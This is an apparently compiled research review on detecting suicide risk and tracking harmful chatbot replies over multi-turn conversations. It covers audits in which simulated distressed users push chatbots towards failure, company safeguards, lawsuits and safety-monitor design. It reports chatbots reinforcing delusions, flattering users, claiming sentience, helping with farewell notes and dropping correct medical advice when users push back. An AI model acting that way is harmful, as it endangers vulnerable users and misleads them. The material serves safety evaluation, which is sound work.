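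In the opposite case, a caller expresses strong emotion but states no intent. *Deep Learning and Large Language Models for Audio and Text Analysis* (2024) describes a 13-year-old girl who called a Chinese hotline. She was severely depressed and felt helpless but did not say that she wanted to die. The hotline's own scale and a GPT model both gave her 6 points out of 16, a low to moderate risk, and the follow-up recorded suicide. A system that relies on explicit plans would miss callers like her. Only 45.9% of people at risk disclose their suicidal thoughts, according to a figure cited by Levi-Belz and colleagues.

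People may also become calmer shortly before they die by suicide. In *Gender differences in suicide-related communication of young suicide victims*, relatives and others who knew the young people described 13 of them as more "relaxed" or "happy" between a day and several weeks before their deaths. One parent remembered coming home to a daughter who looked better than she had in years. *Men’s Behavior and Communication in the Days Prior to a Suicide* found that being more relaxed and in a better mood were among the most common changes relatives noticed. A systematic review, *Signs of current suicidality in men*, cites similar accounts of conversations in the last days, in which the men showed no negative mood or their mood had improved.

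These accounts come from bereaved people looking back, who are likely to remember a peaceful last evening. The accounts also include no comparison with the many people who feel better because they are recovering. Nearly all calm messages are harmless, so calm is useless as an alarm. Still, the accounts are a reason not to treat improvement as proof of safety.

Professionals are often misled too. According to *Eight ‘truths’ about suicide*, about 27% of people who die by suicide in the UK had been in contact with mental health services in the preceding year. Of those with a risk assessment from their last contact, 83% were rated as low or no risk. The assessments can still have some value, because a large low-risk group can account for many deaths even if each member's risk is small. But the finding limits what a monitor could achieve by learning to imitate such ratings.

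A system that tracks distress over a conversation could make the problem worse. In *A machine learning approach to identifying suicide risk*, Broadbent, Medina Grespan and colleagues (2023) trained a language model on 5,992 chats from SafeUT, a crisis app in the western United States. The counsellors had rated about 15% of the clients as at higher risk. The model's AUC was 0.90, but it found only 62% of those clients.

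The researchers also recalculated the model's risk estimate after each message in three chats. The estimate jumped when a client stated a wish to die, and rose when a distressed client stopped replying. In one chat it fell towards the end, as the distress eased and the conversation became casual. The model's final answer for that client was lower risk, but the counsellor had rated the client as higher risk.

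Four reviewers read all 32 chats in which the counsellor had rated the client as higher-risk and the model had not. In 20 of them, the client's original concern had been resolved by the end, so the model may have given the calmer ending too much weight. The reviewers agreed with the model's rating in 15 chats and with the counsellor's in 17, so in at least five chats they still considered the client to be at higher risk even though the concern had been resolved. Some counsellors may also have known about a client's earlier contacts, which were not available to the model.

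One precaution is to have a language model read the whole transcript and to warn it that a reassuring ending doesn't rule out risk. *Beyond Simulations* (2026) does this for conversations with Ash, an AI therapist. The model decides whether each conversation needs a flag for suicide or self-harm. Its instructions distinguish ordinary exhaustion from suicidal thoughts expressed indirectly, and include the warning that "Denial or minimization can coexist with genuine risk".

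## Simulated users in distress: how chatbot conversations go wrong over several turns

When one party to a conversation is an AI assistant, there are two events to forecast. The user may reach a crisis, or the assistant may write something harmful, such as a reply that supports a delusion. Either can lead to the other. In an invented example, a man who has slept three hours a night all week tells a chatbot that he wants to leave his job and start a company. The chatbot admires his energy. Such praise would do most people no harm, but he takes it as confirmation and returns with a bigger, riskier plan. He asks for help with a resignation letter, and the chatbot writes one, which is a riskier reply than its earlier praise.

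It would be unethical to put people in crisis in front of a chatbot just to see what it does, so most researchers write a script or have a second language model play the user. They can send the chatbot as many of these invented messages as they like.

### An audit with 30 kinds of user

Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, audited chatbots using a language model and 30 user profiles written by three psychiatrists. Each profile combined one of five vulnerabilities with one of six aims. The vulnerabilities were depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder and insecure attachment, which involves a strong fear of being abandoned. The aims included getting a belief confirmed, getting permission for something risky, and presenting suffering as admirable. The audit first appeared in February 2026 as *Vulnerability-Amplifying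 Interaction Loops*.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 played every user. Its instructions were to stay in character and steer the chatbot towards a safety failure, but never to ask directly for step-by-step instructions for self-harm or violence. Nine chatbots from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, xAI and Meta each talked to every simulated user three times, for a total of 810 conversations. A conversation ended after ten turns, each consisting of a user's message and the chatbot's reply, or as soon as the model playing the user judged that the chatbot had failed.

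Claude Sonnet 4.5 also scored each reply from 1 to 10 on 13 scales, such as overall concern, support for harmful beliefs and encouragement of dependence. It was given only the reply and the message before it, so a rise in the scores can't be a reaction to an increasingly gloomy transcript. But it could miss a reply that was harmful only in light of something the user had written earlier.

Twenty-seven doctors rated a sample of the same exchanges. Their ratings correlated at 0.49 with the model's and at 0.41 with each other's. The model was therefore about as reliable as another doctor, but any single score is rough. Only ten of the doctors gave a specialty, and none of those was a psychiatrist. A psychiatrist among the authors also rated a third of the whole conversations and agreed fairly well with the automatic scores.

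### Four ways a conversation can go

On average, the replies became more concerning as the conversations went on. The increase was steeper with simulated mania and psychosis than with depression, obsessive-compulsive disorder or insecure attachment. It also came earlier when the user wanted to depend on the chatbot or glorified an extreme state. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest average score for overall concern, at 1.02, followed by GPT-5 at 3.02. Grok 4 had the highest. Claude Sonnet 4.5 still had the lowest score, at 1.9, when GPT-5 played the users and did the scoring.

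A program sorted the 810 sequences of scores into four groups. In the low-risk group, the scores hardly rose. In the gradual escalation group, they climbed over several turns. In the early escalation group, the replies became concerning just after the first turn and stayed that way. In the recovery group, the scores rose and then fell. The groups overlap a good deal, scoring 0.32 on a scale where 1 means perfectly separate. Using three groups scored 0.31, almost the same, so the choice of four is mostly for convenience.

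The design of the audit probably exaggerates the escalation. The simulated user was trying to make the chatbot fail, and the conversation stopped once it had succeeded, so a high score was often the last one recorded. To make the sequences equally long, the researchers repeated the last score up to turn ten, so the shorter conversations could not show a later recovery. They later continued 766 of the conversations to ten turns, and 83.5% of conversations stayed in the same group, so early stopping does not fully explain the groups. But the user kept pushing in the added turns, so the audit measures how chatbots respond to sustained pressure and provides little evidence of how often ordinary conversations deteriorate.

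Weilnhammer and colleagues also tested whether the user and the chatbot influence each other. In each conversation, they took the first chatbot reply that scored at least 7 for overall concern and rewrote the user's preceding message to be calmer. The chatbot's new reply was much less concerning. In a second experiment, they left the user's message alone and replaced the concerning reply with a safer one. Over the next five turns, the chatbot's replies scored about 0.4 points lower than in the original conversations.

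That is a small improvement, but it came from changing one message and did not fade measurably over the five turns. The safer reply may have calmed the simulated user, or the chatbot may just have continued in the style of its own last message. The researchers scored only the chatbot's side, so they can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Making a simulated user angry in stages

Deng, Zhang and colleagues directly controlled the emotions of simulated users in *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (April 2026). The study concerns moral conflict more than mental illness. The users have done something wrong or face an awkward choice, and many make excuses. A language model generated their personalities from 298 existing dialogues.

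In early trials, some simulated users turned hostile at once and others showed no change in emotion. The researchers therefore added a pacing function, which chooses an instruction based on the current turn number, t, divided by the total number of turns, T.

| Turn | t/T | What the simulated user does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | Raises a moral problem, sounding detached or confused |
| 2 | 0.33 | Passes judgement and starts to disown responsibility |
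| 3 | 0.50 | Expresses blame, disdain or frustration |
| 4 | 0.67 | Challenges the assistant and justifies doing nothing |
| 5 and 6 | 0.83 and 1.00 | Restates the position wearily and withdraws |

An emotion classifier confirmed that the instructions worked. Anger and disgust rose from the first turn, peaked around turns 3 and 4, and gave way to a neutral tone in turns 5 and 6. Without pacing, the emotions stayed almost flat. The researchers built in the peak, so it isn't evidence of when real people get angry. But the shift to neutral shows a problem for any system that tracks valence, because the scores would improve in the last two turns even though the user has only given up on the conversation.

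The chatbots failed in several ways. Some repeated the same refusal word for word while the user grew angrier. Some offered a line of sympathy and then a general moral rule. Others agreed with the user's excuses, for example that one broken vase hardly matters to a rich shop. One chatbot first called the incident no big deal, then demanded that the user take full responsibility, and finally offered to go and apologise to the manager in the user's place.

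Gemini 2.5 Flash checked 2,980 conversations for failures of this kind. The table shows the share with at least one.

| Chatbot | Without pacing | With pacing |
|---|---|---|
| Cosmo-3B | 96.3% | 97.3% |
| Emotional-llama-8B | 96.6% | 97.0% |
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 90.9% | 95.6% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 78.9% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 64.4% | 76.9% |

The two strongest chatbots got noticeably worse, while the weaker ones were already failing almost every time. The definition of failure is broad, though, and even conversations on harmless subjects failed 84% of the time without pacing. Three people reviewed 100 of the automatic labels and accepted 92 by majority vote, but accepting a label is easier than choosing the same one independently.

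The anger also may not have caused the extra failures. The pacing instructions make the user argue harder as well as sound angrier, and a chatbot may give in to a persistent argument whatever its tone. Testing the same arguments in a calm tone would separate the effect of anger from the effect of persistence.

### What an average hides

When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in early 2026, thousands of users complained that its successors had lost their empathy. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, March 2026) compared GPT-4o with two newer models, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini. A clinical psychologist wrote 14 scripts of ten user messages each. The researchers ran every script five times per model, and a program scored all 2,100 replies on six scales from 1 to 10, taking the earlier conversation into account.

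All three models averaged 8.7 to 8.8 for empathy. Crisis detection scores rose from 8.41 for GPT-4o to 9.20 for GPT-5-mini, while scores for the safety of the advice fell from 9.70 to 9.28. A warm tone therefore did not indicate whether the model had recognised a crisis.

In one script, a 17-year-old with a history of self-harm is in acute distress. GPT-4o averaged a mediocre 6.76 for crisis detection, but its score fell to 3.6 at turns 2 and 3, as the teenager was disclosing the self-harm. If it scored exactly 3.6 on both turns, it averaged about 7.6 on the other eight. GPT-5-mini's score never fell below 7.8.

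The 3.6 is an average over five runs, and GPT-4o failed to recognise the crisis in two of them. If those two runs scored 1, the other three averaged 5.3, and no single conversation scored near 3.6. A teenager who has only one of these conversations could therefore get a much better or much worse response than the average suggests.

Average scores also include turns with nothing to detect. In a script about a lonely retiree who comes to depend on the chatbot, every model starts with a perfect 10 because the first message contains no sign of a crisis. By turn 8, GPT-4o has dropped to 4.0, while GPT-5-mini is still at 9.87. Adding more harmless messages at the start would raise GPT-4o's average without making it safer.

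An average score can hide how a conversation develops, which is a good reason to score every turn and to report the lowest score, when it occurs and how long the scores stay low. When a manipulative user pressed for unsafe medical advice, o4-mini's advice scored only 3 to 4 for several turns in a row, while GPT-4o's scores repeatedly dipped and recovered. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of chatbots' responses to delusional users, also found that conversations with nearly identical average scores could develop very differently from turn to turn.

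However, single-turn scores are less reliable than averages, so the lowest of ten will often be low by chance. Researchers need to repeat each conversation many times, and five runs is not many. Nobody has yet checked the scores from Keeman and Keeman's program against human ratings, and one of the two researchers founded the company that makes the program.

The timing of a response also matters in longer exchanges. For *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) sent 15 models the same 30 messages, one a day, from a user who gradually becomes psychotic. Four psychology students rated the replies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 first described the experiences as a possible clinical problem on day 6 and advised the user to step back from the chatbot on day 7. GPT-5.1 Instant first described them as a possible clinical problem on day 7 and did so consistently from day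 21, but never advised the user to step back. Four models never treated the messages as a clinical problem. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so on day 3, which the researchers consider premature because the user had reported only mild oddities. Scoring only the final day would miss both the delays and the premature response.

### Chatbots of 2026

Newer models have since replaced most of the chatbots in these studies and are safer in some respects. The nonprofit Transluce simulated more than 50,000 conversations with dozens of models. Axios reported in *Study: Chatbots are getting better at identifying suicide risk* (2026) that leading models are now far less likely to encourage suicide or reinforce delusions. Most would still help with a task such as writing a farewell note when the user's distress should have been apparent.

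Chatbots that recognise danger don't always reply safely. In *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026) ran 960 conversations of 20 turns with simulated suicidal users through the products' public interfaces. Grok 4.3 recognised the risk in 85% of its conversations, yet 82.5% of them contained five or more instances of harmful behaviour. The figure was 16.7% for GPT-5.5 and 10.0% for Claude Sonnet 5. When the user had a plan as well as suicidal thoughts, GPT-5.5 became safer, while Grok 4.3's figure rose to 100%.

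The newest large test, *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, November 2026), used a language model to play teenagers in 32,555 conversations with 18 chatbots, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok 4.7. When a chatbot offered help or refused a request, the researchers copied the conversation and continued each copy with a different response from the teenager. Because the copies were identical up to that point, any consistent difference afterwards came from the teenager's response.

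When the teenager pushed back against a refusal, the rate at which the chatbots wrongly offered a mental health diagnosis rose by 11.8 percentage points. When the teenager declined outside help, failures to discourage emotional dependence rose by 17.6 points. Instructions telling the chatbot that the user was a teenager and how to respond safely cut these increases to 9.9 and 1.6 points. But the chatbots failed to handle indirect signs of suicide risk properly 52% of the time, with or without the instructions.

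Nine of the chatbots saved the reasoning they produced before replying. Their replies failed 66% of the time when the reasoning didn't mention any risk, 58% when it mentioned the risk but did not include a plan for every step the scoring rules required, and 14% when the plan was complete. When a chatbot deliberately left a step out of its plan, such as suggesting a counsellor, it was almost always because the teenager had already said no.

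Medical chatbots can back down similarly. *SIM-UT* (2026) tested three triage services on WhatsApp. In one exchange, the chatbot correctly told the simulated patient to seek emergency care, then withdrew the advice when the patient played down the symptom without giving any new medical information.

### How far to trust a simulated user

A fixed script gives every chatbot the same test, but the user's next message is the same whether the last reply was kind or cruel. The scripts of Keeman and Keeman and of Sterna and colleagues therefore can't show a chatbot making a user worse. A language model playing the user can react, but only as its instructions and training lead it to, whereas a real user might close the app and phone a friend. The doctors in the February audit found most of the model's messages plausible, which is weaker evidence than showing that real patients would respond to the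 same replies in the same way.

Most of the raters are models as well. In *SAFE-Teen*, the automatic judge matched the majority of clinicians in 91% of cases, but most of these only concerned whether a safety rule applied to the conversation. On how well the chatbot had actually responded, there were just 58 cases to compare, and agreement was moderate. Models can also favour their own work. Weilnhammer and colleagues found that models gave their own replies concern scores 0.9 points lower than other models did, although the main audit avoided this by never letting a chatbot's own model judge it. (Claude Sonnet 4.5 did score its own replies turn by turn, but a different model produced the overall scores.)

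Results can also go out of date even when the model's name stays the same. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* reports that the same model, tested through the same connection two months apart, completely reversed its behaviour. Many audits, including the one from February, also test the model directly, without the filters, instructions and memory that companies add to their products.

Researchers are starting to test longer periods and more realistic material. *Remembering Is Not Enough* (2026) simulates 60 sessions with a crisis halfway through. Some users then insist that they are well, to test whether the assistant simply believes them. DelusionEval, by Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026), gives models the earlier messages from real people's transcripts instead of using a simulated user.

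## Real users in distress: what AI companies measure and flag

Only the companies that run chatbots can count how often real users reach a crisis, and OpenAI has published many of the available figures. It acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) that ChatGPT's safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation gets longer. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline when someone first mentions suicide, but many messages later give an answer that its training should have prevented.

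Very long sessions seem to be uncommon, at least among teenagers. 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese news story based on Reuters, gives figures from OpenAI's first report on teenage users. Teenagers spend an average of less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, and under 2% have used it for more than three hours at a stretch. When ChatGPT suggested a break, nearly half paused or left within five minutes. OpenAI takes this as a sign the reminders work, but some would have stopped anyway, and the story mentions no comparison group.

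### How many users show signs of a crisis

In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gave estimates for three kinds of warning sign.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal thoughts, plans or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Unusually strong emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

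In the second row, the share of users covers only explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. Some people appear in more than one row. ChatGPT had over a billion weekly users by September 2026. If the shares have not changed, about 1.5 million people a week show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

Because such messages are rare, false alarms can distort these estimates. Suppose a detector finds 90% of the messages with suicidal signs and wrongly flags 0.3% of the others, roughly the rate of Cerebral's triage system. Out of a million messages, it would flag about 3,450, although only 500 have such signs. Counting the flags would overestimate the number of messages with suicidal signs about sevenfold.

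OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that it has to tolerate some false positives to get useful recall. But the post gives neither the precision nor the recall of its detectors, and most of its figures are about ChatGPT's replies. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, an automatic test rated 91% of the new GPT-5 model's replies as acceptable, up from 77% for the previous version. OpenAI estimates that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in a set of difficult long conversations. Clinicians who rated replies agreed with each other only 71–77% of the time, so whether a reply is acceptable is partly a matter of opinion.

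### What the systems read and what happens next

OpenAI runs several safeguards, which use different amounts of a person's history.

| Safeguard | What it reads | What happens after a flag |
|---|---|---|
| Routing | Parts of the current conversation | A reasoning model, which works through a problem before replying, takes over |
| Safety summaries | Notes on earlier conversations | ChatGPT replies more cautiously |
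| Parental alerts | The teenager's messages | Staff review the case and may alert a linked parent |
| Trusted Contact | An adult user's discussion of self-harm | Staff review the case and may alert a person the user has chosen |

In October 2025, OpenAI described the routing as a response to signs of acute distress. The routing does not predict what the user will do later.

The safety summaries come closest to using how a person's distress changes over time. Suppose someone tells ChatGPT on Monday that they can't see a reason to go on. On Thursday they open a new chat and ask for help writing a note to go with some things they are giving away. The second request is ordinary by itself. OpenAI says in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) that a model now writes these summaries, which are short factual notes about such earlier messages, keeps them for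 a limited time and uses them only for serious safety concerns. They describe the messages in words, like the summaries that researchers used to forecast quarrels on GitHub, and do not track a valence score.

In OpenAI's tests of long single conversations, the rate of safe replies improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. Across separate conversations with GPT-5.5 Instant, it improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. The post doesn't give the starting rates. If these are relative improvements, 50% could mean a rise from 60% to 90% or from 20% to 30%, and in the second case the model would still fail most of the time.

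OpenAI also tested whether the notes made ordinary conversations worse, and users had no meaningful preference between replies with and without them. This suggests that the notes don't harm the quality of everyday replies, but it doesn't measure how often the system writes a note about someone who is not at risk.

OpenAI's parental alerts began in September 2025. According to an OpenAI help page, software detects teenagers' prompts that indicate a serious self-harm concern, and trained reviewers then look for signs of acute distress. HLTH's *OpenAI Introduces Parental Controls With Mental Health Notifications* (2025) reports that OpenAI accepts occasional false alarms. In August 2026, OpenAI extended the alerts to eating disorders (*Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, 2026).

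The first step in flagging self-harm therefore appears to rely on individual prompts, though the software may also use context that OpenAI has not described. Reviewers probably see more, since OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) says that they consider the surrounding conversation and relevant behaviour over time, though it is mainly about violence.

Adults who use ChatGPT can choose a Trusted Contact, who has to accept the role in advance. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that when the software detects a serious concern, ChatGPT first tells the user that it may notify this person. Reviewers then decide whether to send the alert, and OpenAI aims to finish the review in under an hour. Cerebral's specialists usually reached a decision within about ten minutes, although they had far fewer messages to review. The alert mentions self-harm but contains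 no part of the conversation. The feature protects only people who set it up, and NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) notes that doing so may be difficult for someone in crisis.

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, described a similar first step in *Protecting the well-being of our users* (2025). A classifier looks for signs of suicide risk in the current conversation on Claude's website and app, and can display a banner with sources of help. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4.5 replied appropriately to 98.6% of single messages with a clear risk, but in only 86% of longer conversations. Its predecessor, Opus 4.1, did so in 56% of the longer ones. Like OpenAI's figures, these measure the replies, not the classifier's accuracy.

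Common Sense Media (2025), a nonprofit that assesses technology for children, found that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI had become better at handling explicit talk of suicide but still consistently missed other mental health conditions common among young people.

### An outside test of the alerts

Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) tested OpenAI's parental alerts. Testers set up more than a dozen new teenage accounts, linked each to a parent account, and played four invented teenagers in crisis. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour. All of them included explicit statements about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating, and none led to an alert.

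The testers received four alerts on two accounts they had used for weeks. On the first account, they sent 541 messages that psychiatrists had judged in advance to warrant a crisis referral. They received two alerts, one three hours and one three days after the first such message. On the second account, they sent 251 such messages and received two alerts, each within an hour of the testing on that subject. Neither of these two alerts included the time of the conversation.

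Common Sense Media concludes that alerts seem to depend more on a history of sensitive conversations than on the severity of any one message. If so, a teenager who has used ChatGPT only for homework could disclose a crisis without a parent hearing about it. That would be a serious weakness, because most people who disclosed suicidal thoughts to the Hong Kong counselling service did so within their first ten messages.

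But the older accounts also gave the system many more chances to send an alert. It sent four alerts for 792 serious messages, or one per 198. If every serious message had that same chance of triggering an alert, whatever the account's history, and the testers sent 20 of them from each of 12 new accounts, they would receive no alerts at all about 30% of the time. (The real chance per message could be higher, since OpenAI may hold back repeated alerts to the same parent.) Whether or not account history matters, the system sent no alert for many explicit messages.

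OpenAI disputes the test. It told Common Sense Media that two accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can work, and later added this to a help page. ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) quotes the company as saying most of the testing may have ended before the controls were active. Common Sense Media replied that some accounts had been linked for longer than three hours, but did not say how many. ABC News also notes that Common Sense Media receives money from OpenAI. A more conclusive test would link all the accounts a day in advance and send the same messages from new and old ones.

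### The flagged messages in Raine v. OpenAI

Court documents give a rare account of how often one user's messages were flagged over several months. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. Their complaint alleges that OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. Flagged messages allegedly rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week in April 2025. According to the complaint, OpenAI's systems never ended a conversation or alerted anyone.

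OpenAI denies responsibility. In a November 2025 court filing, it argued that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, that he had suicidal thoughts long before he used it, and that he had broken the company's terms of use. It also said the complaint quoted his chats selectively.

If the family's figures are right, the system could have flagged him from single messages, without tracking a trend. Even an alarm that required 90% confidence in a single message would have sounded 23 times, but there was nobody to respond. In August 2025, OpenAI described human review for users who were planning to harm others, but for self-harm it described only automatic measures, such as blocked replies and hotline referrals.

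An alarm based on the trend in a user's flagged messages could still have helped reviewers decide which cases to open first. Suppose two users each have three flagged messages in a week. One is a novelist who has had about three a week for a year because of a character in her book. The other had none until last month. An alarm based on single messages would not distinguish between these two users.

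Repeated flags can also make an alarm more credible, but less so when their errors share a cause. If 20 flags each had an independent 50% chance of being wrong, the chance that all were wrong would be about one in a million. But the novelist's flags are all wrong for the same reason, so another 20 would add almost nothing to the alarm's credibility.

A trend alarm would also need a threshold, and a low one would often cause false alarms. If someone averages 2.5 flagged messages a week and the flags occur independently, five or more will occur by chance in about 11% of weeks. An alarm set at twice the average would therefore go off about every nine weeks for this person, even if nothing had changed. A rise to 20 would be very unlikely to be chance, but waiting for it would use up much of the warning time.

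The number of flags can also go up because someone uses the chatbot more. Three flags in 150 messages and 20 in 1,000 are both 2%. The greater use might itself be a warning sign, but a different one from increasing despair. A flag is an estimate of whether a message concerns self-harm, not a measure of emotion, so flags could increase while the user's mood stayed the same.

The chatbot's replies matter too. *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is “helping people when they need it most”* reports that the complaint alleges ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, six times as often as Adam did. That total doesn't distinguish harmful replies from appeals to call a hotline, so a monitor would have to judge what each reply said.

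One case also cannot show how well a trend alarm would work, because the family's lawyers examined Adam's messages after his death. To calculate the alarm's precision, OpenAI would have to count the other users who had a similar rise in flagged messages and find out what happened to them. It has not published such a count, and it usually cannot know what happens to a user who stops writing.

Many similar lawsuits have followed. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported in February that a California court had combined a number of them into one proceeding. There were 33 coordinated cases by December 2026, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The court has not yet decided whether OpenAI can be held legally responsible for such deaths.

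### Mood in ordinary conversations

Most people who talk to a chatbot about their feelings are not in a crisis. In *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025), Anthropic classified 2.9% of conversations with Claude as emotional or personal. It had Claude rate the sentiment users expressed near the beginning and end of these conversations. On average, users expressed slightly more positive sentiment at the end, and Anthropic found no clear sign that the conversations generally grew more and more negative.

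The result helps a company learn whether its product usually depresses people, but it is much less useful for finding the conversations in which someone gets worse. If 97 conversations improved by 0.1 and three got worse by 0.8, the average would still rise by 0.07. Polite thanks at the end can also improve the score, as on the crisis text lines. Anthropic cautions that expressed sentiment in one conversation does not show a lasting benefit.

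In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab used classifiers to search more than three million conversations for emotional cues, such as signs of loneliness or dependence. They also ran a trial in which nearly 1,000 people used ChatGPT for 28 days and answered questions about their well-being. A small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional cues, and very heavy users reported more dependence.

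The direction of that link is uncertain, because the researchers randomly assigned the kind of chatbot and the type of conversation but not how long people used the chatbot. Lonely people may use ChatGPT more. Even so, the concentration of cues in a small group suggests monitoring individual users over weeks, since an average over millions of conversations can't track them. This requires keeping more of their private history.

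### Harm in a good mood

Looking for low valence can miss users who are in danger but feel wonderful. In August 2025, OpenAI gave the example of a user who enthusiastically tells ChatGPT that they are invincible and can drive around the clock after two nights without sleep. The company admitted that ChatGPT might not recognise the danger and might reinforce the belief by showing curiosity. Every message in such a conversation could have high valence. Arousal would also be high, but so would that of someone who has just passed an exam, so the evidence of danger is what the user says about sleep and driving.

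OpenAI has also acknowledged that GPT-4o sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), by Moore, Mehta and colleagues, examines such problems in 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from using chatbots. The team labelled the messages with 28 codes and found that users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages, while the chatbots misrepresented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of theirs. Only 69 of the users' messages expressed suicidal thoughts, so a detector for suicide risk would have missed most of these problems.

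Declarations of romantic interest and claims by the chatbot to be sentient were much more common in longer conversations, though any kind of statement is more likely to appear in a longer one. A word list would score a declaration of love as very positive, so the measured tone might grow steadily more positive while the user lost touch with reality. The 19 participants came forward because they had been harmed, so their logs cannot show how common such spirals are, or how many long, affectionate conversations do no harm.

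Anthropic has studied a much larger and less selective sample. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues had Claude examine 1.5 million conversations for signs that it might be distorting a user's beliefs, values or actions. They found a severe risk of this in fewer than one in 1,000. In some of the worst conversations, Claude emphatically agreed that the user was being persecuted or had a grand destiny. Users gave higher approval ratings to conversations with a greater risk of distortion, so a company that treated user satisfaction as a sign of safety would sometimes mistake risky conversations for safe ones.

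Conversations with someone in despair can contain positive words. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* (2026) describes a Lebanese father who is suing OpenAI over the death of his 15-year-old son. He says that "flourishing" and "eudaimonia", a Greek term for a life well lived, came up 32 times in three of the boy's sessions with ChatGPT. According to the father, the boy came to believe that someone with a character like his was bound to suffer. A program that counted positive words would have scored each use of "flourishing" as a good sign.

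## Comparing the cases: could these signals monitor an AI assistant?

A safety monitor is a system that checks conversations with an AI assistant and flags those that may need action. Research on quarrels, crisis chats and chatbots gives some idea of how well such a monitor could work. In the table, the Wikipedia and Reddit results come from Gemma2, the best model in the benchmark by Tran and colleagues, except where CRAFT is named.

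| Event | Whom the system watches | Signal | Accuracy | Warning time | What the history adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal attack on Wikipedia | All the editors | Text so far | 69.2% correct | About 3 comments (CRAFT) | 1.5 points from comment order (CRAFT) |
| Comment removed for rudeness on Reddit | All the commenters | Text so far | 71.0% correct | 3.9 comments | 2.3 points, or 8.8 if only the last forecast counts |
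| Toxic comment on GitHub | Everyone in the thread | Summary of how people talk | 85% recall, 7.4% false positive rate | Not reported | Tracking tone caught 14 more of 159 threads |
| Texter leaves a crisis line early | Texter and counsellor | Text so far | 73% correct | 3 turns | Not measured |
| First mention of suicide or self-harm in a Hong Kong chat | Help-seeker | Words in ten messages | AUC 0.79 | Up to 10 messages | Not measured |
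| Crisis message to Cerebral | Patient | Words in one message | 98% recall, 66% precision | None (detection) | Not used |
| Crisis in a simulated dialogue | User | Dialogue so far | F1 of 56.9 out of 100 on the exact turn | An earlier hint in 49% of dialogues | Not measured |
| Harmful reply to a simulated user | Chatbot | Score for each reply | Correlation of 0.49 with doctors | None (detection) | Not used |
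| Self-harm concern on ChatGPT | User | Messages and notes on earlier chats | Not published | Not published | 39% improvement in safe replies across chats |

The cases can't be ranked by their accuracy figures, because 71% on balanced data and 98% recall on rare events measure different things. Most of the warnings come only a few turns ahead, which can mean hours on Reddit. But a chatbot answers in seconds, so four turns may take only a couple of minutes, which is too little time for a person to step in.

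Using a conversation's history makes a single alarm only slightly more accurate, but it helps more in judging the conversation's current state. Most of these systems take text as input, so the improvement may come from something other than emotion.

The cases differ most in which emotional changes signal danger. Valence may fall before a quarrel, but a texter in crisis starts low and often dips before recovering, and a user with a growing delusion may sound happier with every message. No single rule about rising or falling valence would work for all three.

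### Averages and changes in psychology

Psychologists have asked a similar question about people's moods over days and weeks. In *Complex affect dynamic measures add limited information*, Dejonckheere, Mestdagh and colleagues (2019) combined 15 studies in which 1,777 people repeatedly rated their emotions in daily life. They calculated 16 measures for each person, including the averages of positive and negative emotion, their standard deviations, and inertia, which is how strongly one rating resembles the next. They then tested how well each set of measures explained differences in well-being between people.

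| | Averages only | Averages and standard deviations | All 16 measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depressive symptoms | 22% | 21% | 20% |
| Life satisfaction | 18% | 18% | 17% |
| Borderline symptoms | 21% | 28% | 27% |

The percentages can fall as measures are added because the researchers tested each model on people it had not been fitted to. Variability improved predictions only for symptoms of borderline personality disorder, which involves rapid mood swings. Even there, the more complex measures did no better than the standard deviation.

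One of those measures is the average squared change from one rating to the next. It is 0.038 for Marta and Joel's six messages, and it stays the same if the messages are reversed so that the quarrel ends in thanks. None of the 16 measures is a slope, so the study did not test whether a steady decline matters. It also compared people's moods with their well-being over roughly the same period and did not try to predict later well-being.

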